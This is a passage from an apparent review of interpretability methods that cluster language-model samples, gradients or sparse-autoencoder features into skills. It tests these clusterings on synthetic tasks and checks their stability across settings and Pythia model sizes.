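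With a = 1, there are 7,069 points, so the average cluster contains 71 points at k = 100 and 14 at k = 500. The 100 largest subtasks hold about 5,100 points, so at k = 100 the other 1,900 or so must share clusters with points from other subtasks. At k = 500, a perfect result would need some clusters of only two or three points, and if noise hides such small groups, the algorithm has to split larger ones to produce 500 clusters. Each k therefore gives a different curve of size against rank, and the slope also depends on which ranks the researcher includes. The team used the outer edge of all the curves taken together because its slope was steadier.

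They then fixed d at 1,000 and σ at 2, because these values gave the curves most like the language model's, with a similar sag in the middle and a steep drop at the end. With these fixed, they varied the true exponent a from 0.8 to 1.5. The measured slope followed a but was off by about 0.2, and they based their error estimate on this difference.

The simulated data are very noisy. Two points from the same subtask have a cosine of about 0.2, and two from different subtasks have a cosine of about 0. The simulation adds 1 to the cosine to get the strength of a link, so a point in a subtask of ten has a total link strength of about 11 to the rest of its subtask and about 7,059 to all other points.

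For the language model, the team measured a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. The quanta hypothesis predicted −1.08, based on how fast the loss falls as Pythia models grow. The team found this agreement to within 0.2 encouraging but called the measurement "quite imprecise". The parity result weakens the evidence further, because the slope measured there was off by 0.3. If QDG flattened the language model's slope by as much, the true value would be about −1.5, well away from the prediction. The simulation also assumed that every point belonged to a separate subtask, so it can't show whether data without separate skills would produce similar curves.

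### Embeddings and losses on a reasoning task

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* compared different signals on the same samples. The task, LEGO, gives the model a chain of five assignments in shuffled order and asks for the value of one variable. Skill 1 is giving the value of the first variable in the chain, skill 2 that of the second, and so on up to skill 5. If the chain begins "a = 1, b = not a, c = b", a question about c needs skill 3.

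The researchers took 500 samples, 100 for each skill, and used k-means to divide them into five clusters. They first clustered the samples by their embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent a text. They then clustered the same samples by their loss at 120 points in each of the ten training runs, or 1,200 numbers per sample.

| Signal | Skill labels recovered, average of 10 k-means runs |
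|---|---|
| Embedding from Sentence-BERT, a separate text model | 23.9% |
| Embedding of the last token, before training on LEGO | 24.8% |
| Average embedding of all tokens, before training on LEGO | 25.2% |
| Embedding of the last token, after training on LEGO | 38.4% |
| Losses over ten training runs | 61.0% |

Clusters have no labels, so researchers usually score them by matching them to skills in whichever way fits best. With five equally common skills and 500 samples, a random division would score about 24% this way, compared with 20% for guessing. The first three signals therefore did little or no better than chance.

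The 38.4% score may be due more to the model than to the use of embeddings. The embeddings came from a model trained on randomly sampled data for 6,000 steps. In the paper's main experiments, models trained this way always got skill 1 right but scored only 48% to 58% on the other four, where chance is 50%. If the model used for clustering was similar, it had not learned four of the five skills, so clustering could not have found them. A method that perfectly separated skill 1 and divided the rest at random would score a little over 40%.

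The loss-based method also had an advantage that it wouldn't have on ordinary text. Each of the ten runs used a different random mixture of the five skills, so samples of the same skill would tend to share a pattern across runs, improving early in runs with plenty of that skill and later in the others. The researchers could vary the mixture this way only because they already knew which skill each sample belonged to.

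Scores varied little over the ten k-means runs, with a reported spread of 1.6 percentage points for the loss-based method. This doesn't show that the clusters are stable, because two runs can both be 61% correct and make different mistakes.

### Position and carrying in addition

An addition task shows more directly how the signal limits what clustering can find. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, then clustered 5,000 digits of its answers. Each digit has a position, from thousands to ones, and may receive a carry. In 345 + 278 = 0623, the 6 and the 2 receive carries.

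Clustering the digits by their loss curves during training recovered position fairly well, because the model learns the four positions at different times, but it did not recover carrying. The team measured recovery of carrying by the largest share of carries in any cluster. They call this share homogeneity, but purity is a better name because homogeneity is also the name of an entropy measure. They considered only clusters whose carries were mostly in the tens and hundreds, since a carry into the thousands just means writing a 1. The best purity was 0.514. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens 45% of the time and the hundreds 49.5% of the time, so a cluster that mixed the two positions and ignored carrying would score about 0.47.

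The team's own method of splitting the loss by direction is called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). If training moves the weights from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, the change in the loss L on sample x due to movement along direction b is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor measures how steeply the sample's loss slopes in that direction, and the second how far the weights moved in it. Adding up these changes gives each digit one curve per direction. The team used up to 50 directions in which the loss curved most strongly at successive points in training, with a separate clustering for each.

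| Curves used for clustering | Best purity for carrying | Share of carries in that cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Change in loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |
| POLCA, curved directions, checkpoints in random order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 30.4% |
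| POLCA, curved directions | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |

Excluding digits that the algorithm set aside as outliers, the best POLCA cluster contained about three quarters of the carries and almost nothing else. POLCA had many more clusterings to choose from than the plain loss did, which tends to raise its best score by chance. But a single lucky cluster is unlikely to explain the result, because the next two scored 0.946 and 0.903.

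Random directions reached 0.902, so most of the improvement came from splitting the loss at all rather than from the choice of directions. The choice matters much more for finding late breakthroughs. The team dated a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and counted it as late if it came after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. With random directions, only 3.1% of clusters had a late breakthrough, compared with 35.5% for the directions of strong curvature. Either set can therefore be used to separate carries, but the two would lead to very different accounts of when the model learned its skills.

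These scores are also a best case, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task, including a minimum cluster size of 150. They also compared several ways of finding directions and kept the one that did best on it.

### Newer tests

In the original parity task, every sample needs exactly one skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, named this independence as one of the task's main limitations. In their version, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the corresponding task bits together. A clustering that puts each sample in one group can't fully represent such a sample. They trained 40 networks, which differed only in their training seed, on four simple subtasks and the combination of all four, and only 27 learned the combination. Because networks trained on data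 with the same skills learned different ones, a correct clustering would sometimes have to differ from the labels.

Minniti and colleagues used a task with more structure, turning numbers such as 346 into English words. At successive points while training a small transformer, they measured how much each update helped with each predicted word. They then looked for sets of predictions that benefited at the same times, allowing a prediction to belong to several sets. They stopped adding sets when the next one would explain less than 3% of the variation in a layer, which gave 13 candidate skills. With a threshold of 1%, there were 22.

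The team scored each candidate by choosing the simple description, such as "after *hundred*", that best fitted it on the word predictions for 2,048 numbers, then testing that description on the predictions for another 2,048. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.70. Using separate data for the final score makes this a fairer test than tuning and scoring on the same task. However, the score only measures whether each candidate has a simple description, not whether the method found every skill the task requires. The team found no reusable component for zeros inside a number such as 3002, where the transformer made its largest errors. The model may therefore have lacked this skill, though the team notes that it could also be spread over several components.

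The method assumes that a prediction either needs a skill or does not. On new data, the candidate skills explained between 45% and 53% of the variation in each layer. A standard decomposition with the same number of components, which allows graded and negative values, explained 75% to 79%. Less restricted methods usually fit better, but a gap this large suggests that much of the pattern isn't all-or-nothing.

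Experiments on larger language models also raise doubts about using task labels as ground truth. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks and, for each variant, found the connections in a model that contributed most to its answers. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models, and each variant's connections also worked for the other variant in only 43 pairs.

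In one of these tasks, the model reads a list of which object is in which box and must say what one box contains. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the connections found for the first object listed recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on questions about that object, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The further apart two objects were in the list, the less their sets of connections overlapped. This looks more like a continuum than one skill or eight, although the researchers built the data from eight separate cases.

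When clusters and labels disagree, researchers can also blame the labels. *GradientSpace* (2025) clustered training examples on finance, creative writing, mathematics and coding by their gradients, and some clusters mixed these subjects. The typical words of one cluster included "function" and "return" as well as "price" and "calculate". The paper interprets this as evidence that gradients reflect similarity in learning rather than subject labels. That may be right, but if researchers treat a match as recovering known skills and a mismatch as finding new ones, no result can count against the method. The labels can only test a clustering if researchers commit beforehand to using them as the standard.

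The largest recent benchmark with known answers tests sparse autoencoders rather than clusters of samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations from known features (16,384 in the standard version), some of which are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They found that one type of autoencoder could reconstruct the activations better without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test whether common quality scores track how well an autoencoder recovers those features. Skill clusters need a similar check, since tight or well-separated clusters might also fail to match the true skills. But the benchmark uses artificial activations, so it can't show which skills a model learns from text.

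### From known skills to natural text

The skills that researchers can find depend on the signal they cluster. In the addition model, carrying is hidden in the plain loss curves and becomes visible when POLCA splits them. Repeating the plain clustering with other seeds might give the same groups every time and still miss carrying, so stable clusters are not evidence that the signal captures every skill. Two signals can also give different clusters of the same samples without either being wrong, since position and carrying are both real properties of a digit.

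The definition of a true skill also depends on who builds the test. For addition, *Skill-it!* treats each digit position as a skill and doesn't list carrying. Clusters that matched digit position exactly would score perfectly against that list but fail the carrying test of Kangaslahti and colleagues.

If a method can't recover skills from an artificial task, where they are separate, known in number and free of the ambiguities of language, we have little reason to trust it on ordinary text. Success on such a task is weaker evidence, because ordinary text lacks the features that made the task easy. On sparse parity, for example, a trained network has either solved a subtask or not. Michaud and colleagues point out that the losses of language models don't fall into two such groups, and most tokens seem to depend on several skills.

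Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to English Wikipedia, with clustering settings similar to those they had tuned on addition. They had no true labels from which to calculate purity, so they looked for clusters with a simple grammatical description, based on the parts of speech of the token and the three before it. They found at least one such cluster in 22 of 26 directions. A continuum of abilities could produce such clusters too. The artificial tasks can't rule that out, because their designers gave every sample definite skill labels and so never tested whether the method would wrongly divide a smooth range of abilities.

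## Clustering the same model again with other settings

Nobody has labelled ordinary text with the skills it requires, so researchers can't score its clusters for accuracy as they can on parity or addition. They can still keep the model and samples fixed, change one setting of the procedure and measure how many samples change groups. Researchers have tried many settings on language models, but mostly to find a clustering they liked, and they seldom report how closely the resulting clusters agree.

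### Number of clusters

Michaud and colleagues plotted cluster size against rank for many values of k and measured the slope of the curves' envelope, which follows the largest size that any k produced at each rank. The slope was −1.24, while the quanta hypothesis predicts −1.08. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the envelope fell about 17-fold, compared with a predicted 12-fold. Some of the individual curves did not look like clean power laws.

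Simple arithmetic already pushes such an envelope towards a slope of −1. With N samples, the cluster of rank r can hold at most N/r of them, because r clusters of at least that size have to fit into the total. Suppose the data had no natural groups and the algorithm always cut it into k equal parts. The curve for each k would be flat at N/k and stop at rank k, and the envelope over all k would be the line N/r, with a slope of exactly −1. Equal parts aren't essential. If the clusters keep the same relative sizes as k changes, the size at rank r can be written as (N/k) · f(r/k), and the envelope is

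max over k of (N/k) · f(r/k) = (N/r) · max over u of u · f(u)

which also has a slope of −1, whatever the function f.

The predicted slope is only 0.08 from this baseline, and Michaud and colleagues estimate their measurement's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The measured slope is 0.16 from the prediction and 0.24 from the baseline, which favours the hypothesis only slightly. The method has some value, since the envelope did follow the true exponent in the team's simulations, but it would be much more informative for a hypothesis that predicted a slope far from −1.

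The lower end of the envelope also comes from very small clusters. The cluster of rank 100 can hold at most 100 of the 10,000 samples, and sizes fall 17-fold from there to rank 1,000, so the cluster of rank 1,000 has at most about six. No single clustering has all the sizes on the envelope. For example, a run with 400 clusters ends at rank 400, so the sizes beyond that rank come from runs with more clusters.

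The curves' main limitation is that they don't show which samples each cluster contains. Shuffling the samples among clusters of the same sizes would leave every curve unchanged but lower the ARI to about 0. Michaud and colleagues could have compared the runs directly, because each run assigns every sample a label. The table of similarities took a few hours to compute on one graphics processor, and the same table can be used for every k. Calculating an ARI between the runs with, say, 200 and 400 clusters would have taken almost no extra computing time, but they don't report one.

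In an older study, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the activations for about 210,000 occurrences of words in news text and chose the number of clusters by eye. They settled on 1,000 to avoid having many clusters with over 1,000 occurrences or many with fewer than five different words. They had tried the silhouette score and the elbow method (choosing the number beyond which clusters tighten only slowly), but found both unreliable.

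Their algorithm starts with every occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total spread. It has no random start, and going from 1,000 clusters to 999 merges one pair and leaves the rest unchanged. Clusterings with similar k therefore agree closely whatever BERT has learned, so a high ARI between them would be a property of the algorithm. In QDG, a new k also changes the coordinates, so a high ARI would be evidence about the model. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reuses the same procedure to explain the predictions of text classifiers.

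Human judgement did not single out 1,000 as the right number of clusters either. Annotators looked at 279 clusters from BERT's last layer and found 243 of them meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters could merge with their nearest neighbour in the tree and still form a meaningful group. One such pair was decimal numbers used as percentages and decimal numbers used for sums of money. Dalvi and colleagues take the split as a sign that BERT makes a fine distinction. With fewer clusters, a researcher would have found one group of decimal numbers and could have called that a concept too.

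Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, searched more systematically for a good number of groups. They studied nine thinking models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. They averaged the activations over each sentence of reasoning and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these averages. Each SAE had only 5 to 50 features, and three could be active at once. An SAE with so few features works much like a clustering algorithm, and each sentence belongs mainly to its strongest feature. They tried ten dictionary sizes at six layers of each model, for a total of 540 combinations.

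To score a combination, one language model read example sentences for each feature and wrote a title and description for it. Another then graded the resulting list of categories in three ways:

- Consistency: how accurately it could pick out a category's sentences from the title and description, as an F1 score.
- Completeness: how well sentences fitted their assigned categories, on a scale from 0 to 10.
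- Independence: the share of pairs of categories that it rated as serving clearly different functions.

The average of the three measures rose with dictionary size, so choosing the highest score would have favoured large dictionaries. The team instead looked for an elbow, the point where the gains level off, and placed it at 10 to 20 categories overall. It could be lower for individual models, and they chose sizes from 5 to 15. Locating an elbow takes judgement, and their plots make it hard to see how much the choice affected the scores, because they rescaled every measure within each model so that the worst combination scored 0 and the best scored 1, however small the difference. The grading model also agreed only moderately with human annotators, at 0.45 to 0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect.

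Even 15 categories may be too many for some models. For the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model, two of the three categories that fired most often on a set of competition mathematics problems were "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Calculation Steps". Either the SAE split one kind of sentence into two categories, or the two features differ in a way their titles don't describe.

Venhoff and colleagues then used the categories to steer the base models from which the thinking models had been trained, and which don't reason at such length. The base model wrote the answer. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the program chose one of a few trained vectors according to the strongest category in the thinking model's activations, and added it to the base model's activations. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and thinking model for the four thinking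 models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, but only about 11% for the five whose training included imitating worked solutions.

When the team picked categories at random in two of the reinforcement-learning models, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The categories therefore carry information about what helps the base model at each point. This doesn't show that one dictionary size is better than another, because the vectors were fitted to the categories of the chosen dictionary. A dictionary of 30 features with its own trained vectors might have done as well, but the control experiments did not include one.

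### Clustering seed

The most direct test of the clustering seed comes from a study of reading. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) studied why language models predict how long people look at a word better than surveys that ask people to guess the next word. One possible reason is that a model gives different probabilities to near-synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa". To remove that distinction, they ran k-means on the token embeddings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and gave each word the total probability of its cluster.

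They ran k-means five times for each of six values of k (20, 40, 80, 100, 500 and 1,000) and computed the ARI for all ten pairs of runs at each k. They plot the scores without listing them, and report that agreement fell as k rose but stayed far above zero throughout. An ARI above zero means only that two runs agree more than random groupings would on average. Without null data for comparison, we can't tell from the scores or their fall with k which groups are real.

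The ARI is roughly the square of the share of tokens that keep their group from one run to the next, assuming many clusters of equal size and that the other tokens scatter at random. If that share is q, two tokens from the same group stay together with probability q². The ARI is therefore about 0.81 when 90% of the tokens keep their group, and about 0.5 when 70% do.

These are clusters of words, not skills. GPT-2's token embeddings are the same in every context, and the groups at k = 80 include emotions, body parts and family members. Skill clusters group predictions, which depend on all the preceding text. Stable word clusters don't imply stable skill clusters, and gradients may be much noisier than embeddings.

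The five runs with 80 clusters also fit reading times almost equally well, so Nair and Oh could draw the same conclusion from any of them. Some words changed groups between runs, but for a purpose like theirs, that matters less than whether the conclusion stays the same.

Venhoff and colleagues tested the effect of the random seed on one of their SAEs, which has 15 features and comes from the middle of the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the thinking model fixed and trained the SAE five times, so the SAE's seed serves as the clustering seed. For every two runs, they paired the features one to one to align their directions as closely as possible, and counted a pair as matched if its cosine was above 0.7. On average 93.3% of features matched, ranging from 80% to 100% over the ten comparisons, and the mean cosine was 0.886. They contrast this with the rate of about 30% that earlier work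 found for large SAEs, and conclude that the categories come mainly from the activations rather than the seed.

The 0.7 threshold may be too easy to pass. In an appendix, the team reports that cosines between the categories of one SAE were consistently near 1, which is why it did not use them to measure whether the categories differ. If that also holds for the SAE in the seed test, a feature could have a cosine above 0.7 with many features of another run, including ones for quite different kinds of sentence. Matching features at random instead of optimally would show how much of the 93.3% comes from this. An ARI between the sentence assignments of two runs would avoid the problem because it compares how the runs group sentences rather than the directions of their features.

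### Similarity measure and representation

QDG converts the cosine between two gradients into an angular similarity, but other conversions are just as reasonable. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.2 have an angular similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for unrelated ones. Michaud and colleagues used one plus the cosine in their simulations, which gives 1.2 and 1. Setting negative cosines to zero and keeping the others would give 0.2 and 0. All three versions put pairs with positive cosines in the same order, but spectral clustering also depends on the size of the similarities, because it adds up the weights of the links it cuts. With the last version, the background of weak links between unrelated samples would largely disappear, and the clusters could change.

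Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, changed what the similarities measure. They clustered predictions of the same small Pythia model, whose official name, Pythia-70M, also counts the parameters that translate tokens into vectors and back. Like QDG, they kept only predictions that the model got right with confidence and left out those it could copy from earlier text. They then tried five kinds of input to the clustering:

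- the model's activations
- the activations of SAE features
- the estimated effect on the correct answer of setting each activation to zero
- the same effect for each SAE feature
- the gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters, as in QDG

An activation shows that information is present in the model, while an effect shows that it matters for the answer. For example, a feature for legal language might be active throughout a court opinion but contribute nothing to predicting a closing bracket. Clustering by activations could then group the bracket with other legal text, while clustering by effects could group it with other brackets. For most inputs, the team could also handle contexts of different lengths by either summing over all positions in the text or using only the last few.

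The gradient version differed in other ways too. For the first four inputs, Marks and colleagues used spectral clustering on 8,192 samples. For gradients they wanted 100,000 samples, too many for spectral clustering, so they used k-means. They first compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random matrix, which roughly preserves distances but adds another random choice. If the gradient clusters differed from the activation clusters, it would be unclear whether the signal, the algorithm or the number of samples was the cause.

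For spectral clustering, the chosen k was the one that gave the most clusters with more than one context. This rule avoids single-sample clusters, but the count is highest when every cluster is a pair, which for 8,192 samples would mean 4,096 clusters. Data without any skills would also have a k that maximises this count, so the rule sets how fine the clustering is without testing whether that level suits the model.

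Marks and colleagues give examples of their clusters and call evaluating them an open problem. They don't report how closely the clusters from different inputs agree. Both they and Michaud and colleagues found a cluster in which the model continues a numbered sequence. This is encouraging because the two teams used different samples and settings, but a theme can recur even when most of the samples around it move to other clusters.

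Their analysis of that cluster also raises a doubt about its boundaries. When they traced which SAE features produced the predictions, they found some that increment numbers in general and others that react only to a particular number, such as a 3 that appeared earlier after the same word. In another cluster, where the model predicts "to" before a verb, they found two separate mechanisms, one for phrases like "excited to" and one for phrases like "asked us to". Clustering by a signal that separates these mechanisms would split the cluster, and the undivided cluster isn't obviously the better candidate for a skill.

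Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five similarity measures on the same data and scored the results. They clustered SAE features instead of samples, using about 16,000 features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2b. They ran text from 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features fired in each block. They then used each measure to calculate how strongly pairs of features co-occurred, and applied spectral clustering to the values.

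The measures can disagree sharply about which features belong together. Take two rare features that each fire in 1% of blocks but never in the same one. Then take a rare feature that fires in 1% of blocks, and only in blocks where a common feature, present in half of all blocks, fires too. The definitions give these values:

| Measure | Definition | Two rare features, never together | Rare feature, always with the common one |
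|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | Share of blocks where both fire or neither does | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Jaccard | Blocks with both, divided by blocks with at least one | 0 | 0.02 |
| Dice | Twice the blocks with both, divided by the sum of the two features' blocks | 0 | 0.04 |
| Overlap | Blocks with both, divided by the rarer feature's blocks | 0 | 1 |
| Phi | Correlation between the two features' yes-or-no records | −0.01 | 0.10 |

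Simple matching makes the unrelated pair look almost identical, because it counts every block in which neither feature fires as a match. The overlap coefficient gives the second pair the highest possible score, even though the common feature usually fires without the rare one.

Li and colleagues compared each of the five clusterings with a sixth, based on the cosines between the features' directions in activation space, but did not compare the five with one another. They measured agreement by adjusted mutual information (AMI). The phi clustering agreed best with the sixth, with an AMI 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly permuted labels. In a second test, they predicted a feature's group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

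Such figures show that the agreement isn't due to chance, but not that the two clusterings agree closely. With 16,000 features, the AMI of permuted labels hardly varies, so even weak agreement lies many standard deviations above it. If both clusterings had two groups of equal size, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an AMI of only about 0.06, with roughly 64% of the features in matching groups, compared with 50% by chance. With more groups, 954 standard deviations would correspond to a higher AMI. The comparison with permuted labels also doesn't rule out that the features form a continuum, for example from program code to conversation, which both clusterings cut in half.

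One coarse group, made up of features that fire mainly on code and mathematics, appeared with all five co-occurrence measures. With phi, it also remained when k rose from two to three. Two clusters separated code and mathematics from English text, and the change to three mainly split the English features into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. However, this broad division follows the subject of the text and is much coarser than the several hundred skills that QDG is meant to find.

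### Layers and parameters

Dalvi and colleagues grouped the same word occurrences into 1,000 clusters separately at each layer of BERT. To compare the layers, they counted the clusters in which at least 90% of the words shared an existing linguistic label. In the last layer, 297 clusters matched a part of speech and 229 matched a pattern of capital letters, but only 20 matched a shared string of characters.

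The pattern was very different in the lower layers. Clusters based on shared strings were most common in the embedding layer and became steadily rarer in higher layers. Clusters based on suffixes peaked in the lower middle layers, and those matching parts of speech and other grammatical labels were most common in the middle and upper layers. The match between clusters and groups of words with related meanings, as defined by two dictionaries, was closest in layers near the bottom. Clusters of words that begin a sentence appeared only in the last layers.

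So the same words, clustered by the same algorithm with the same k, would give different lists of concepts depending on the layer. But the counts don't show how many words changed groups. If the share of nouns in a cluster falls from 91% to 89%, the cluster no longer counts as a match, even though its membership has hardly changed. Conversely, two layers could have the same number of noun clusters but divide the nouns in completely different ways. The ARI between layers would measure how closely the groupings agree, and it is easy to compute because every layer has the same word occurrences.

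The differences between layers don't make the clusters arbitrary. BERT may hold information about spelling in its lower layers and about grammar in its upper ones, in which case each clustering describes a different stage of the same computation. The choice of layer can also affect how closely two similarity measures agree. Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions tended to fire together, but less so in Gemma's first layer than in its middle one.

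For gradients, the corresponding choice is which parameters to include. Michaud and colleagues left out the weights that translate tokens into vectors and back, partly for the reasons they gave about inputs and outputs and partly because there are so many of these weights. In Pythia-70M they make up about 51 million of the 70 million parameters. The weights on the output side also favour grouping samples by their correct token. Let h be the model's final vector at some position, u_v the output vector for token v, and p_v the probability that the model gives to v. If the correct token is y, the gradient of the loss with respect to u_y is (p_y − 1) · h, and for every other token it is p_v · h. When the model is confident, the largest part of this gradient belongs to the correct token. The gradients of two samples with different answers would therefore overlap little in these weights, even if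 the model used the same mechanism for both.

Leaving these weights out doesn't remove the influence of the answer. The gradients of all earlier layers are computed backwards from the gradient with respect to h, which is

Σ_v p_v u_v − u_y

This vector points away from the output vector of the correct token and towards the average of its rivals. QDG ignores the length of gradients, so only the direction matters, and it is similar for any two samples with the same answer and rivals. The attention and MLP gradients that QDG uses all start from this vector. This may be one reason most QDG clusters consist of predictions of a single token.

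The answer probably has the most influence in the last layers, where the signal has passed through the fewest other weights. Clustering the same samples once by early-layer gradients and once by late-layer gradients would show how much the groups depend on the answer. Michaud and colleagues don't report this comparison, or one between clusterings with and without the weights they omitted. Marks and colleagues left out the same weights. Neither team gives an ARI between gradient clusterings that differ in k, similarity measure or layers.

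## Comparing clusters across training runs and model sizes

The ARI uses only each sample's cluster label, so it works just as well when the labels come from two different models. Researchers can give both models the same passages, cluster the same predictions in each, and compare the resulting groups. The models can differ in size or use different attention heads for the same job, because the score doesn't depend on the vectors that were clustered.

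To compare clusters between two models, both must split text into the same tokens, as all Pythia models do, or their samples won't correspond. The clusterings must also cover the same samples. QDG drops tokens that a model predicts with a loss above 0.1 nats, so a larger model would keep many tokens that a smaller one drops. An ARI between the two could cover only the tokens that both predict well.

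### The need for a baseline

SAE features are harder to compare. Each SAE lists its features in an arbitrary order, so a researcher must first match the features of one SAE to those of another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this for SAEs trained on the same model, with the same data in the same order, so that only the SAEs' random starting weights differed. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations. For each kind of vector, the paper used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

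Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared only 42% of their features by this rule. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. SAEs of an older type overlapped more between seeds, as did SAEs trained for longer.

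These experiments vary the SAE's seed and keep the model fixed, so they measure the instability of the method. Any comparison between models needs this measurement as a baseline. Suppose someone trained one SAE on each of two Pythia runs, matched their features, and found that 40% were shared. Two SAEs trained on a single run would share about as few, so the result would not show that the two runs had learned largely different things.

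An adjusted Rand index of 0.5 between the skill clusters from two training runs could mean that the models learned different skills, or that the clustering procedure scores only 0.5 when repeated on one of them. Only the amount by which the score between runs falls below the repeat score is evidence that the models differ. The repeat must include every random step. Gordon and colleagues estimated each entry of their susceptibility vectors from 400 random draws of weights near the trained ones, so a fair repeat would redo these draws as well as the clustering.

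### Susceptibility clusters from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters

Gordon and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of clusters across model sizes. They found their 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, the smallest of six Pythia models they studied, using 780,000 samples from 13 parts of The Pile. After standardising the susceptibility vectors, they linked each sample to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer pairs. For a group of samples S, they defined conductance as

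Cond(S) = w(S, rest) / min(vol(S), vol(rest))

where w(S, rest) is the total weight of the links from S to all other samples, and vol adds up the link weights of every sample in a group. A group with no links to the outside scores 0, and a group whose links all lead outside scores 1.

Each random-walk search for a cluster ranked about 10,000 samples. If the group with the lowest conductance contained more than 99% of them, the algorithm treated it as part of the dense main body of the data and discarded it. The algorithm also rejected groups of fewer than 20 samples, and it continued until less than 0.1% of the samples remained untried. The 510 clusters contain 976 samples on average, so they cover at most 498,000 of the 780,000 samples. Anyone calculating an ARI would first have to decide how to treat the rest, which make up more than a third of the data.

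Gordon and colleagues then tested whether these clusters persist in five larger models. For each model, they computed susceptibility vectors for the same samples, built a network of links, and calculated the conductance of the original clusters in that network. The clusters' conductance was well below 1 in all five models, compared with about 1 for random groups of samples. The researchers conclude that the clusters are genuine patterns and not artefacts of a small model.

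Random groups are a very weak baseline, however. A random group of 976 samples makes up about 0.13% of the data, so about 99.9% of its links lead outside in any model. A group that kept 10% of its links inside would have a conductance of 0.9 and about 80 times as many internal links as chance would give, but few people would call it a cluster.

A cluster can also have low conductance even if a larger model no longer separates it from other clusters. Suppose the larger model merges two equally large clusters from Pythia-14M. About half of each sample's links would then lead to its own old cluster and half to the other, so each old cluster would have a conductance of about 0.5. If four clusters merged, each would have a conductance of about 0.75. Low conductance therefore shows that samples from one cluster tend to stay near each other, but the larger model could still have far fewer and broader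 clusters.

Clustering the larger models afresh did give fewer groups:

| Model | Clusters | Model components measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Nearly all the new clusters were easy to interpret, and most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the lower counts in larger models. Random draws of weights may cover a larger model less thoroughly. Larger models also have more components to measure, which makes the vectors longer and may make distances noisier. Finally, larger models may respond to more patterns in text, so that more samples are mixtures between clusters.

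Only the last of these explanations is about what the models have learned. If it is correct, larger models have more skills even though the algorithm finds fewer clusters, so the cluster count is a poor guide to the number of skills. The length of the vectors can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M have the same number of measured components but differ by 104 clusters, and Pythia-160M has more clusters than Pythia-70M despite having nearly three times as many components. The team also used different sampling settings for the two largest models, which favored low-loss weights more strongly. Without repeated runs on one model, we can't tell how much the counts would vary by chance.

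The table also can't show whether the 249 clusters in Pythia-1.4B are mergers of the 510, a subset of them or a different division of the same samples. An ARI for each pair of models or the conductance of the larger models' clusters in Pythia-14M would help to answer this, but the paper reports neither.

### Clusters that share a token

In many of the 510 clusters, every sample has the same predicted token, such as the exponent 2 in algebra problems. The average entropy of the predicted tokens in a cluster is 1.23, equivalent to two or three equally common tokens. Samples that share a predicted token might stay together in any language model. Susceptibilities, like QDG's gradients, depend partly on the correct token, because the loss depends directly on that token's output vector.

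A stronger test would compare each cluster with a control group from outside it that has the same predicted tokens in the same proportions. For example, the control for the cluster of commas in lists of email addresses from the energy company Enron could be other commas. If both groups had similar conductance in Pythia-1.4B, the cluster's survival would show only that the model treats commas alike.

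The control should also match the source of the text. Many clusters come from a collection of program-generated mathematics problems that repeat the same few phrasings. When two samples have almost the same preceding text, any model is likely to process them similarly. For the Enron cluster, the strictest control would be other commas from the same emails.

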